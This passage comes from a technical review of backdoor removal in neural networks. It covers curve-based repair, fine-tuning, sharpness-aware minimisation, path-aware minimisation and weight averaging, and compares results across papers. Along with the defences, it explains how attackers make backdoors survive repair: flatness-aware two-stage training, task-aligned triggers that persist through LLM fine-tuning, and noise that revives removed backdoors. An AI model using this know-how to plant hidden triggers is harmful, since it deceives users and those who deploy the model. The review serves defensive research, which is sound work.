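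Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, tested the curve against the same attack, and it failed less badly. With only 500 clean images and $t = 0.3$, ASR fell from 98.5% to 30.2%. The gap between the two error rates was 56 points, far more than Nguyen and Tran found with five times as much data. The second endpoint may explain the difference. Nguyen and Tran do not say how they made theirs, but their triggers seem to have worked along the whole curve. A separately trained network would normally have its own generator, so their two endpoints may have been closely related.

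The object-tracking test mentioned earlier did use two separate networks. *Few-Shot Backdoor Attacks on Visual Object Tracking* reports training a second backdoored tracker from a different random start and joining the two with a curve. The repaired tracker's precision was 82% to 84% on ordinary videos. On videos with the trigger, it was 25.5% with no clean data, 17.3% with 5% clean data and 22.1% with 10%. Low precision on these videos means the trigger still makes the tracker lose its object, so the clean data did not help.

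*Untargeted Backdoor Watermark* (2022) describes a backdoor that a dataset's owner plants to show later that someone trained on the data without permission. It makes a network mislabel triggered images without steering them all to one label. The researchers report that it resisted the curve method "to some extent". They attribute this to the fact that the method includes fine-tuning, which had not removed the backdoor on its own either.

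### The comparison with fine-tuning

In the original experiments, the curve's main advantage over plain fine-tuning was a lower ASR. Wu and Wang repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, 500 clean images and six attacks, averaging five runs of each. They fine-tuned at two learning rates. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then ASR.

| Trigger | Curve, $t = 0.3$ | Fine-tuning, rate 0.01 | Fine-tuning, rate 0.02 |
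|---|---|---|---|
| Corner patch | 86.0% / 5.7% | 90.5% / 11.7% | 87.2% / 3.0% |
| Noise blended over the image | 88.3% / 13.6% | 92.1% / 47.2% | 89.0% / 10.2% |
| Input-aware, one target | 86.3% / 30.2% | 88.7% / 1.0% | 84.9% / 1.7% |
| Input-aware, all targets | 84.5% / 35.2% | 89.1% / 1.4% | 83.8% / 1.8% |
| Patch on correctly labelled images | 86.9% / 12.8% | 91.3% / 12.5% | 88.3% / 1.2% |
| Faint stripes | 85.9% / 0.5% | 91.2% / 0.4% | 88.6% / 0.4% |

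At the higher rate, fine-tuning had a lower ASR than the curve on all six attacks and slightly higher average clean accuracy. At either rate, it almost eliminated the input-aware backdoor, which the curve only weakened. This suggests that the backdoor is not especially durable under training on clean images, and that its survival is at least partly due to the curve.

The result on the blended trigger supports the warning by Zhao and colleagues that a defender cannot tell which learning rate is right, since the lower rate left an ASR of 47%. But a cautious defender who always chose the higher rate would have done better than the curve method throughout, while losing about as much clean accuracy.

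Fine-tuning was also faster. Wu and Wang measured 94 seconds for fine-tuning and 286 for the curve, although fine-tuning took 2,000 training steps and the curve only 800. Each step on the curve took between seven and eight times as long, whereas Garipov and colleagues had measured an overhead of less than 50%. With 500 images, a pass over the data is only four batches, so work that the code repeats on every pass, such as recomputing batch-normalization statistics, may account for much of the time. A defender with one network must also make a second endpoint before starting. Five minutes is still a short time for removing a backdoor, and the curve's weaker results matter more than its speed.

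### One network at both ends

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) reported less favourable results for fine-tuning in *Neural Attention Distillation*. They proposed a repair that fine-tunes the backdoored network while a second, already fine-tuned copy guides its internal activity. They compared it with the curve method on six attacks, giving every method 5% of the clean training data (2,500 images for CIFAR-10). The network was a WRN-16-1, a small ResNet variant whose clean accuracy before repair was only 81% to 86%.

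Their default test used the same backdoored network for both ends of the curve. In another test, they replaced one end with a fine-tuned copy, as Zhao and colleagues had suggested for a defender with only one model. The table lists the ASR after each repair. Before repair, it was 95% to 100%.

| Trigger | Fine-tuning | Curve, same network twice | Curve, one end fine-tuned | Attention distillation |
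|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner patch | 17.2% | 4.7% | 6.0% | 4.8% |
| Patch computed from the network | 71.8% | 41.3% | 53.3% | 19.6% |
| Noise blended over the image | 36.6% | 64.3% | 70.7% | 4.0% |
| Patch on correctly labelled images | 75.1% | 33.0% | 42.7% | 9.2% |
| Faint stripes | 9.2% | 1.6% | 7.3% | 2.5% |
| Reflections (traffic signs) | 14.4% | 8.8% | 11.0% | 3.2% |

Both versions of the curve beat fine-tuning on every attack except blended noise. Changing the endpoint made the curve slightly worse on all six attacks, and the researchers concluded that different endpoints do not improve the method.

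That conclusion is narrower than it sounds, because a curve from a network to itself is hardly a curve. If $w$ is the backdoored network and both ends equal $w$, the Bezier formula becomes

$$\phi_\theta(t) = w + 2t(1-t)(\theta - w).$$

This path runs in a straight line from $w$ halfway to the bend $\theta$ and back. At $t = 0.3$, the point the researchers used, the repaired network's weights are 58% the original backdoored weights and 42% the bend. The bend starts at $w$ and moves only through training on clean images, so the test measures fine-tuning followed by a partial return to the starting weights. Neither set-up connects separately trained networks, the case in which Zhao and colleagues got their best results.

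The researchers suggested that complicated noise in a trigger hinders the training of the path. This is hard to accept as stated, because the path trains on clean images that never contain the trigger. They also chose the main setting of their method separately for each attack, which a defender who doesn't know the attack could not do. Their method took 10 passes over the data, compared with 100 for the curve. When they raised the clean data to 20% of the training set, both methods removed nearly all the backdoors, while fine-tuning left an ASR about 10 points higher.

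The other test with a single network is by Li, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations*. They fine-tuned the given model to make the second endpoint, and gave the defender 1,000 clean CIFAR-10 images and a ResNet-18. They also tuned each rival method's settings to show its best results. These are their figures for the curve when every triggered image should go to a single target:

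| Trigger | Clean accuracy | ASR | Triggered images labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pixel | 88.9% | 1.4% | 85.7% |
| Slight warping of the image | 88.1% | 2.7% | 80.0% |
| Small random patch | 87.5% | 14.5% | 75.7% |
| Invisible, a few pixels | 85.3% | 29.0% | 9.3% |
| Faint chessboard | 81.3% | 60.2% | 31.5% |
| Invisible, whole image | 86.9% | 97.7% | 2.1% |

The last column shows that a drop in ASR did not always mean the network had recovered the correct labels. After the repair, the invisible trigger of a few pixels produced the attacker's label 29% of the time and the correct label only 9% of the time, so most triggered images got some other wrong label. The problem was clearer in the all-targets attacks, where ASR fell to 12% or less for every trigger, but for five of the six the network labelled at most 35% of triggered images correctly. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast,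 had found that their repaired networks mostly classified triggered images correctly.

The repair depended heavily on the amount of clean data. With 100 clean images, the ASR of the small random patch was still 80.8% after the repair. Zhao and colleagues got 5.3% with a ResNet and only 50 images, using two separately trained endpoints. The networks and training recipes differ, so the comparison is not controlled, but it is consistent with the suspicion that a network and its fine-tuned copy are too close together for the curve between them to remove the backdoor.

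One result in the paper favours the curve. On a network with no backdoor, it reduced clean accuracy by only 0.4 points, while Wu and Wang's pruning method reduced it by 18.8. This difference matters to a defender who doesn't know whether a model is backdoored. These comparisons also depend a lot on who runs them. Wu and Wang had reported that pruning reduced clean accuracy by 1.5 points on average and brought ASR below 1% on five of six attacks. In the tests by Li, Xiang and colleagues, which used twice as many clean images, pruning left ASR at 47% on the invisible whole-image trigger.

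### Federated learning

In federated learning, many users train copies of a shared network on their own data, and a server averages the copies. A malicious user can plant a backdoor through their copy, and the server has many networks of the same architecture to connect. *Mode Connectivity and Data Heterogeneity of Federated Learning* (2023) examines paths between the users' networks and the shared one on ordinary image classification. The paths are either straight lines or trained paths with one bend.

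A repair built on such paths would face two problems. Each user in those experiments made one pass over their data per round, so the copies probably stay close to the shared network, as a fine-tuned copy does. The server also usually has no clean data to train a curve on, because the arrangement is meant to keep data with the users.

### Choosing a point without the trigger

Every ASR above depends on the value of $t$, and the papers do not agree on one. Zhao and colleagues used values from 0.1 to 0.7. Li, Lyu and colleagues used 0.3, as did Wu and Wang. The object-tracking researchers used 0.5 and credited the choice to Zhao and colleagues, while Nguyen and Tran gave 0.1 as the example from Zhao and colleagues' paper. Li, Lyu and colleagues describe 0.3 as the point with the best result in their corner-patch test, but a defender without the trigger cannot search for the best $t$ this way.

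Clean accuracy doesn't reliably show whether a repair has removed the backdoor. In the tests by Li, Xiang and colleagues, one repaired network with a clean accuracy of 86.9% had an ASR of 97.7%, while another with a clean accuracy of 88.1% had an ASR of 2.7%. Of the six triggers, repair reduced accuracy most for the faint chessboard, yet the ASR was still 60%. Measuring clean accuracy also uses up clean data. A defender who sets aside ten of 50 images for checking can only measure accuracy in steps of ten percentage points.

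In their patent application, Chen and colleagues choose the furthest point along the curve that still meets a set accuracy. Accuracy recovers near the far end, so this rule, read literally, would lead to the second endpoint, which may have a backdoor too. The defender would instead have to move away from the first network and stop as soon as accuracy drops below the limit.

Using a fixed position on the curve is simpler. A value just above 0.25 is within the ranges that Zhao and colleagues found safe against both ordinary and informed attackers, avoids the less accurate middle of the curve, and is close to the 0.3 used in two of the later tests. It is a reasonable default for the kind of trigger in those experiments.

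A defender could also choose $t$ by testing the repair on a known attack. Wu and Wang propose this for their own method, tuning its main setting on a known attack and then using the same value against unknown ones. For the curve, the defender would plant a corner patch in a similar network, repair it and keep the $t$ that worked best. The results of Li, Lyu and colleagues show that this $t$ can fail on another attack. The point that left an ASR of 4.7% for the corner patch left 64.3% for the blended noise. Clean accuracy would not have revealed the failure, since it was almost the same after the two repairs, at 80.9% and 80.3%.

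## 2023 to 2024: where backdoored and clean solutions lie in the loss landscape

Loss on clean data and loss on triggered data form two landscapes over the same weight space. From 2022 to 2024, several groups compared these landscapes to find out where backdoored models lie relative to clean ones. Their results help explain why fine-tuning and the curve method sometimes leave a backdoor in place, and led to new attacks and defenses.

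### Two landscapes over the same weights

The three-weight network that illustrated a limit of the curve method also shows how the landscapes differ. Its output is $w_1w_2x + bs$ for an input $x$ and a trigger signal $s$ of 1 or 0. Suppose that $x = 1$, the correct output is always 1, and the attacker wants an output of 2 when the trigger is present. Measured against the correct output, the losses are

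$$L_{\text{clean}} = (w_1w_2 - 1)^2, \qquad L_{\text{trig}} = (w_1w_2 + b - 1)^2 .$$

The backdoored network $(1,\ 1,\ 1)$ and the clean network $(1,\ 1,\ 0)$ both have zero clean loss, as does every network on the straight line between them. Clean training therefore does not change $b$. The triggered loss, however, falls along this line from 1 at the backdoored network to 0 at the clean one. Training on a few triggered examples with correct labels would move the backdoored network along the line toward the clean one.

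Some researchers instead compute the loss on triggered inputs using the attacker's labels. This backdoor loss, $(w_1w_2 + b - 2)^2$, is 0 for the backdoored network and 1 for the clean one, so it slopes in the opposite direction from the triggered loss, which uses the correct labels. A high triggered loss means the backdoor works, while a high backdoor loss means it has been removed.

Ordinary tests can miss a backdoor in a trained network. In *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026), a four-layer language model reproduced its planted behaviour 99.3% of the time and matched a clean model's accuracy on ordinary tests.

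### Models that rely on different cues

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) asked in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* how the loss landscape connects networks that solve the same task by different means. For example, one classifier might recognise an object by its shape and another by its usual background, and both can score well on ordinary photographs.

Their definition of mechanistic similarity starts from the factors that produce an image, such as shape and background. An intervention changes one factor and leaves the others alone. A model is invariant to an intervention if its loss does not rise, and two models are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to exactly the same interventions. Whether two models count as similar therefore depends on which interventions are considered. A backdoored model and a clean one count as different only if those interventions include adding the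 trigger, which a defender doesn't know.

The team planted its own cues in the data to control what the networks learned. In one dataset, it added a 3×3-pixel box to each CIFAR-10 image, in a position that depended on the label. Networks pick up this easy cue in preference to the picture. The team then tested them on images with the box, without it, with the box in a random position, and with the box unchanged but the picture replaced by one from another class.

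Lubana and colleagues found that the loss stayed low along a trained quadratic curve, the same shape that Zhao and colleagues used, between networks trained with and without the box. The straight line between the networks crossed a loss barrier, even after the team reordered one network's neurons to match the other's. From results like these, they conjectured that if no straight low-loss line joins two minima, after allowing for symmetries such as neuron order, the two models must use different mechanisms. They proved a version of this for a network with one hidden layer and simplified data.

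The conjecture does not cover models that are connected by a straight line. The loss on clean data stays level along the line between the networks $(1,\ 1,\ 1)$ and $(1,\ 1,\ 0)$, although only one has a backdoor. A defender who finds that two downloaded models are linearly connected on clean data therefore cannot conclude that both are clean or that they share a backdoor.

Even a barrier can be hard to interpret. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) points out that reordering neurons is not the only way to change a network's weights without changing its output, and that straight low-loss paths often appear once researchers account for such symmetries. Lubana and colleagues had judged that symmetries other than neuron order were unlikely to matter much. If they matter more in transformers, the architecture behind most language models, a barrier there may come from an unmatched symmetry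 rather than from a difference in mechanisms.

### Fine-tuning that forces a barrier

Lubana and colleagues also trained networks on images with the box and fine-tuned them on images without it. With small or medium learning rates, the fine-tuned network usually stayed linearly connected to the original and kept relying on the box. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared between the two networks, and the fine-tuned one stopped relying on the box. When the box always predicted the label in the original training data, the network learned nothing useful about the rest of the image, so fine-tuning changed its mechanism at any learning rate.

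The team turned this into a method called connectivity-based fine-tuning. Let $\theta_C$ be the network that relies on the cue and $\theta$ the network in training. The method minimises the sum of three terms:

1. The ordinary loss of $\theta$ on images without the cue.
2. A barrier term, $\mathbb{E}_t\,\big|\,1 - L_{\text{cue}}\big((1-t)\theta + t\theta_C\big)\big|$, where $L_{\text{cue}}$ is the loss on images with the cue. It pushes the loss at random points on the line between the networks up to 1.
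3. An invariance term, which draws together the average internal representations of each class with and without the cue.

The barrier term moves the network away from its old mechanism, and the invariance term stops it from learning another that also uses the cue. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 when 60% of the original training images had the box and the repair used 2,500 images without it.

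| Method | No box | Box | Box in random place | Box on wrong picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, medium rate | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Fine-tuning, small rate | 75.8% | 98.7% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
| Connectivity-based | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.8% |

In the last column, an answer is correct if it matches the box, so a high score means the network's predictions depend on the box instead of the picture. Ordinary fine-tuning left this dependence in place, while the new method almost entirely removed it. The new method worked less well on CIFAR-100, where the repaired network's answers still matched the box on 46% of the mismatched pictures when the box had been in 90% of training images.

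The result is relevant to backdoors because accuracy on clean data can look fine after fine-tuning while the unwanted cue still controls the output. The method is less useful against them, because its second and third terms both need examples with the cue, and a defender who had such examples could simply train on them with correct labels.

A trigger also differs from these cues in how it relates to the label. The box agreed with the correct label in training, so removing it lowered the network's accuracy and left errors for fine-tuning to correct. A backdoored network already classifies clean images correctly by their ordinary features, so its clean loss is close to zero before fine-tuning begins, and there is even less to correct.

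### Are backdoored models in sharper minima?

Other work studies the loss landscape around a single model. A minimum is sharp if the loss rises steeply when the weights move a little, and flat if it rises slowly. Researchers usually measure sharpness with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$, gives the curvature in the steepest direction, and its trace sums the curvature over all directions.

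Networks that compute the same function can differ in sharpness. The two-weight networks $(1,\ 1)$ and $(2,\ 0.5)$ both return their input unchanged, but $\lambda_{\max}$ is 4 for the first and 8.5 for the second. Sharpness also depends on the data used to measure it. In the three-weight network, $b$ adds no curvature to the clean loss, so sharpness measured on clean data would not reflect $b$.

Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2023) claimed in *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* that backdoored models reach sharper minima than clean ones because they have to fit two kinds of data. They measured sharpness on clean CIFAR-10 training images with an 18-layer ResNet variant, then repaired each network with about 1% of the clean training data. Each cell in the table gives $\lambda_{\max}$ and then ASR.

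| Trigger | Before repair | All layers fine-tuned | Last layer fine-tuned | Last layer, natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner patch | 574 / 100% | 4.4 / 4.9% | 556 / 98.3% | 2.8 / 1.9% |
| Blended image | 716 / 100% | 4.7 / 4.8% | 542 / 97.3% | 2.4 / 0.4% |
| Trojan patch | 616 / 100% | 3.4 / 3.8% | 613 / 96.3% | 2.7 / 2.6% |
| Dynamic pattern | 564 / 100% | 2.3 / 4.7% | 447 / 93.6% | 1.2 / 1.2% |

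The natural gradient is an update rule that accounts for curvature. In every cell of the table, the backdoor survived where the minimum stayed sharp and disappeared where it became flat. This is a strong association, but the table includes no clean network given the same repairs. If fine-tuning on a small clean set flattens any network a hundredfold, the drop in $\lambda_{\max}$ is a sign that the weights have moved a long way, but it does not explain why the backdoor disappeared.

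In a follow-up, *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024) tracked $\lambda_{\max}$ during training and found that the gap between backdoored and clean networks became clear late, after about 100 epochs. They also gave a theorem that the loss of a backdoored model has a larger smoothness constant than that of a clean one. This constant is an upper limit on the curvature anywhere in weight space, so a larger value allows a sharper minimum but does not imply one. The evidence that backdoored models have sharper minima therefore comes from the measurements.

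### Fine-tuning with sharpness-aware minimisation

If sharpness kept a backdoor in place, training that seeks flat regions should remove it. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is such a method. At each step it moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss most, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, applied it to clean data:

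$$\min_w \; \max_{\|T_w^{-1}\epsilon\|_2 \le \rho} L_{\text{clean}}(w + \epsilon).$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the temporary move, $\rho$ limits its size, and $T_w$ is a diagonal matrix of the absolute values of the weights, which lets large weights move further than small ones.

Plain fine-tuning on 5% of the clean CIFAR-10 training images lowered the attack success rate (ASR) of a blended trigger only from 97.7% to 82.2%. The network already fitted the clean images, so the gradients were tiny and the weights hardly changed. The gradients were also no larger for the neurons that respond to the trigger than for the others.

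With SAM, the ASR of the same backdoor fell to 4.9%. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the average ASR was 95.7% before repair, 38.8% after plain fine-tuning and 2.5% with SAM, and clean accuracy did not suffer. On Tiny ImageNet, which has more classes and larger images, SAM reduced the average ASR to 1.2% but also lowered clean accuracy from 56.4% to 52.2%. Plain fine-tuning kept clean accuracy at 55.8% but left the average ASR at 41.8%.

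Zhu and colleagues explain the gain in terms of weight size. Neurons that respond strongly to the trigger tend to have large weights, and the version of SAM they use perturbs large weights most, so it shrinks those neurons. This explanation does not depend on the backdoored minimum being sharp.

Zhu and colleagues' results for plain fine-tuning also conflict with those of Karim and colleagues. Both groups used CIFAR-10, the same type of network, a learning rate of 0.01 and 100 passes over the clean images. With 1% of the clean data, Zhu and colleagues found that fine-tuning left an ASR of 88% for the blended trigger, while Karim and colleagues got 4.8%. Both measured the same quantity, so different losses cannot explain the gap. Clean accuracy fell by 1.4 points for Zhu and colleagues and 6.5 for Karim and colleagues, so Karim and colleagues' procedure evidently moved the network much further,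 probably because of settings other than the learning rate. "Fine-tuning" covers a wide range of procedures, so a single baseline figure for it is not very informative.

### Backdoors trained to resist fine-tuning

An attacker who controls training can also look for flat regions. In *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*, Pham, Ta and colleagues (2024) first measured models along the straight line in weight space from an ordinary backdoored network to its fine-tuned copy. Clean loss and accuracy stayed level along this line, while the backdoor loss rose gradually and the ASR fell almost to zero. The three-weight network shows the same pattern.

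They then trained backdoored networks in two stages, which rehearse the defender's repair:

1. Train on a mixture of clean and poisoned images with SAM, to find a region where the loss on both is flat.
2. Continue on clean images alone at a low learning rate (0.001), with a penalty for changing the weights that mattered in the first stage.

In both landscapes, the loss was nearly constant along the line from the resulting network to its fine-tuned copy, and the backdoor worked along the whole line. The researchers also tested the two components separately. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) of a corner-patch backdoor on CIFAR-10 after four repairs, the last of which is Zhu and colleagues' method.

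| How the attacker trained | Fine-tuning, rate 0.005 | Fine-tuning, rate 0.01 | Attention distillation | Fine-tuning with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.1% | 1.8% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Ordinary, with SAM | 28.6% | 3.1% | 0.7% | 99.99% |
| Two stages, without SAM | 96.3% | 40.5% | 80.0% | 6.1% |
| Two stages, with SAM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Flat training alone defeated only the defence that also searches for flat regions, perhaps because the backdoored model was already in a fairly flat one. Rehearsal on clean data worked better against the other repairs, but the backdoor survived every repair only when the attacker combined the two methods. Flatness therefore only partly explains why these backdoors last.

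Without the penalty, the attacker's second stage needed a low learning rate. The ASR stayed at 100% with a rate of 0.005 but fell to 7% with 0.01. The attack was also weaker on larger photographs. On ten ImageNet classes, fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01 left the corner patch with an ASR of 70% to 77%, compared with 10% for an ordinary backdoor.

A standard bound for smooth functions shows why these ingredients help. *BadCLIP++* (2026), which attacks models trained to match images with text, analyses a step of clean fine-tuning in this way. If $g$ is the gradient on clean data, $g_{\text{bd}}$ the gradient of the backdoor loss, $\varphi$ the angle between them, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\kappa$ the curvature of the backdoor loss, then

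$$L_{\text{bd}}(\theta - \eta g) \;\le\; L_{\text{bd}}(\theta) \;-\; \eta\,\|g_{\text{bd}}\|\,\|g\|\cos\varphi \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\kappa\,\eta^2\|g\|^2 .$$

The attacker wants the left side to stay low. A small clean gradient shrinks both terms that fine-tuning adds, and Pham and colleagues found that their networks had much smaller gradients early in fine-tuning. A flat backdoor loss makes $\kappa$ small. The attacker can also try to align the two gradients, so that $\cos\varphi$ is positive and a step on clean data also lowers the backdoor loss. The defender's main option is to raise $\eta$, because the last term grows with $\eta^2$. This is consistent with the sharp change between $\eta = 0.005$ and $\eta = 0.01$.

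### Different losses, different kinds of sharpness

The reports of sharp and flat backdoors conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different losses. Karim and colleagues measured the curvature of the clean loss in networks that learned a backdoor through ordinary poisoned training. Pham and colleagues sought a flat loss on clean and poisoned images together, and they assessed it with gradient sizes and level lines, not the Hessian. A network could be sharp by one measure and flat by the other. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, avoids this confusion by computing the Hessian separately on clean and on poisoned images, before and after repair.

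Sharpness also depends on how the attacker plants the backdoor. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) compares networks whose weights the attacker edited directly with networks backdoored through poisoning. The edited networks generally had smaller Hessian values, although the two kinds were similar for one type of network with a square trigger. Sharpness is therefore probably a by-product of ordinary poisoned training. A defender who screens models by sharpness could catch careless attackers but miss those who train for flatness or edit the weights.

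### How far a repair moves the model

A low ASR after repair does not show that the backdoor is gone. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, took networks that five methods had repaired and trained them for five more passes on 1,000 images, a few of which had the trigger and the attacker's label. A clean network learned almost nothing from the few poisoned images, but the repaired networks quickly recovered their backdoors. The average ASR rose by about 82 points after the neuron pruning of Wu and Wang and by about 85 after a recent fine-tuning method. SAM fine-tuning was among the methods that failed.

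An attacker cannot usually retrain the defender's model, so the test is mainly diagnostic. But the team also exploited the weakness through inputs alone, by training a small generator to add faint noise to each triggered image so that the repaired network would respond like its retrained copy. This raised ASR by 66 points on average and had little effect on a clean network. Noise made for one repair method also partly worked on others, with an average ASR of 32%. The same risk of a removed backdoor returning applies to LoRA adapters, the small weight updates that people share separately from a language model.

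One repair, exact purification, held up under retraining. It fine-tunes the backdoored network on images with the real trigger and correct labels. To see why it differed, the researchers measured the ASR of $(1-t)W_0 + tW_1$ along the straight line from the backdoored network $W_0$ to each repaired network $W_1$. For the ordinary repairs, the ASR rose above 20% once the backdoored network's share of the mixture passed half. For exact purification, it stayed at or below 2% until that share passed about 80%.

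Min and colleagues concluded that ordinary repairs stop too soon, just past the point where the backdoor fails. The evidence is good, but $t$ is a fraction of the distance between two networks, and that distance differs between repairs. The curves therefore show what fraction of each path is free of the backdoor, but not how long that part is in weight space.

They also concluded that backdoored and repaired networks lie in separate basins, because the error on triggered images rises steeply between them. But they measured that error against the attacker's label, so it is near 0 for the backdoored network and near 100% for the repaired one. A rise between those values does not by itself show a barrier, which usually means that the error somewhere along the path is higher than at both ends. On clean data, Pham and colleagues found that the error stays level along the line between a backdoored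 network and its fine-tuned copy. The two networks can therefore share a basin in the clean landscape and still differ in their error on triggered images.

This matters for the curve method, which Min and colleagues did not test. At $t = 0.1$ on the Bezier curve, the first backdoored network's weights have a coefficient of 0.81. Training moves the bend off the straight line, so this is not equivalent to an 81% share in a linear mix, but a network at this point could well be easy to make backdoored again.

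### Path-aware minimisation

The remedy that Min and colleagues propose, path-aware minimisation, pushes the network further from its starting point. It works on clean images plus images with a reconstructed trigger, all with correct labels, because the defender does not have the real trigger. Each update has three steps:

1. Move temporarily from the current weights $W$ a distance $\rho$ towards the backdoored weights $W_0$.
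2. Compute the gradient of the loss there, where the backdoor is stronger.
3. Apply that gradient to $W$.

In the three-weight network with $w_1w_2 = 1$, the triggered loss is $b^2$, and ordinary training on triggered examples stops at $b = 0$. Path-aware minimisation computes the gradient at $b + \rho$, so it continues until $b = -\rho$. The repaired network ends up beyond the clean solution, so an attacker has to move it further to restore the backdoor. The drawback is that the output on triggered inputs is $1 - \rho$ instead of the correct value, 1.

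The table gives average ASR across the attacks, with 5% of training images poisoned. The networks are ResNet-18 unless stated.

| Setting | ASR after repair | ASR after retraining | Exact purification, after retraining | Clean accuracy, before and after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.2% | 4.6% | 2.2% | 94.6%, 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 1.2% | 5.0% | 3.3% | 94.1%, 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-161 | 1.4% | 4.5% | 2.2% | 89.6%, 87.8% |
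| CIFAR-100 | 0.2% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 78.8%, 75.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1.6% | 7.5% | 0.9% | 73.1%, 68.2% |

This is a large improvement on the other repairs, though the paper's summary slightly overstates the result. The summary reports an ASR below 4.5% after retraining and an accuracy loss of about 2 points, but on Tiny ImageNet the figures are 7.5% and almost 5 points. One attack, whose trigger differs from image to image, recovered to an ASR of 14% on Tiny ImageNet and on ResNet-50.

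The method depends on a usable reconstruction of the trigger. The team also chose $\rho$ separately for each attack on CIFAR-10, using 0.5 for two triggers and 0.9 for the other two. In practice, they suggest raising $\rho$ as long as clean accuracy stays above a set limit, which a defender can do without the trigger. Results changed little once $\rho$ exceeded 0.3.

### Transformers and language models

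Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks and small images, but later work suggests that backdoors in transformers can be more durable. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes an attack that alters only a network's fully connected layers. The defender fine-tuned those layers for 20 passes on about 400 to 700 clean images. The table shows ASR before and after fine-tuning.

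| Dataset | ConvNet | ResNet-18 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | above 99% throughout | 93.5%, 40.3% | above 99% throughout |
| SVHN | 75.5%, 71.1% | falls to 3.1% | 95.5%, 63.6% |
| Traffic signs | 75.0%, 4.9% | 60.8%, 21.9% | 70.8%, 56.2% |

The vision transformer kept more of its backdoor than ResNet-18 on all three datasets, so ResNets, the usual choice in the studies above, may make repair look easier than it is. Clean accuracy was again a poor guide to whether the backdoor remained. On CIFAR-10, the ConvNet's clean accuracy rose from 74.1% to 79.1% after one pass, nearly the 80.2% of a clean network, while the backdoor was untouched. This test covered one attack and a defender who retrained only some layers, so it does not settle how transformers compare in general.

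For language models, clean data can even help a backdoor survive. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) introduces an attack that optimises the trigger to align with the task. The researchers planted such a backdoor in a sentiment classifier built on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model, then fine-tuned the classifier on programming and mathematics problems. Sentiment accuracy fell to 81% and ASR to 67%. When they mixed clean sentiment examples into the same training, accuracy was 87.8% and ASR was 100%. The clean examples preserved both the skill and the backdoor, as the bound predicts when the clean and backdoor gradients point the same way.

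*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a basin around a language model's weights. Inside it the model performs almost identically, and outside it the model loses all its abilities. The paper uses this to derive a limit on how much performance fine-tuning can destroy if the weights move less than a certain distance. A backdoor might also have a basin, in which case a repair would have to move the weights out of that basin while keeping them inside the one for the model's ordinary abilities. This is a conjecture, since the paper studies ordinary abilities and safety training rather than backdoors. Such a repair would be easier if the backdoor occupied its own direction in weight space, a possibility that researchers began to test in 2025.

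## 2024: averaging a backdoored language model with other fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning and the curve method both need clean data and some training. *Here's a Free Lunch* (Arora, He and colleagues, 2024) proposed a repair for language models that needs no data or training. The defender downloads several other models fine-tuned from the same base model and averages their weights with those of the backdoored model. In the main test, averaging six models, five of which had backdoors, lowered the average ASR on film reviews from 95.0% to 23.1%, compared with 18.4% for a clean model. The work this repair takes depends mainly on how many other models it needs.

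### Why averaging should weaken a backdoor

Arora and colleagues' method, which later papers call weight averaging (WAG), is based on the hypothesis that one model's backdoor weakens as more models are added to the average. The added models can have backdoors of their own as long as the triggers differ, because each backdoor then comes from only one model.

Task vectors make the argument more precise. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) splits the task vector of a poisoned model into a clean part, $\tau_c$, and a backdoor part, $\tau_b$. If that model is averaged with $n-1$ clean donors, which have task vectors $\tau_k$, the result is

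$$\theta' = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \frac{1}{n}\Big(\tau_c + \sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\tau_k\Big) + \frac{1}{n}\,\tau_b .$$

All $n$ models contribute to the bracket, and if they learned the same task in similar ways, the mean of their contributions is about as large as any one of them. Only one model contributes to the last term, so the merged model keeps half of the backdoor's weight change when $n$ is 2 and a sixth when $n$ is 6. If two of the six models share a backdoor, the merged model keeps a third. Li, Arora and colleagues (2025) point out in *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* that averaging models with a shared backdoor protects no better than averaging fewer models.

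The three-weight network shows why behaviour need not shrink at the same rate. On a triggered input, the backdoored network $(1,\ 1,\ 1)$ outputs 2 and the clean network $(1,\ 1,\ 0)$ outputs 1. Averaging one backdoored network with $n-1$ clean ones gives $(1,\ 1,\ 1/n)$ and an output of $1 + 1/n$. Suppose the network is a classifier that gives the attacker's label whenever the output exceeds 1.3. The backdoor then always works when two or three networks are averaged, with outputs of 1.5 and 1.33, but never works with four, where the output is 1.25. Real inputs differ in how easily a trigger can change their label, so the ASR of a real model should fall gradually as $n$ grows.

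The defender also needs more donors when the backdoor is stronger. If the attacker had trained $b$ up to 3, the output would be $1 + 3/n$, and the defender would need ten networks to bring it down to 1.3.

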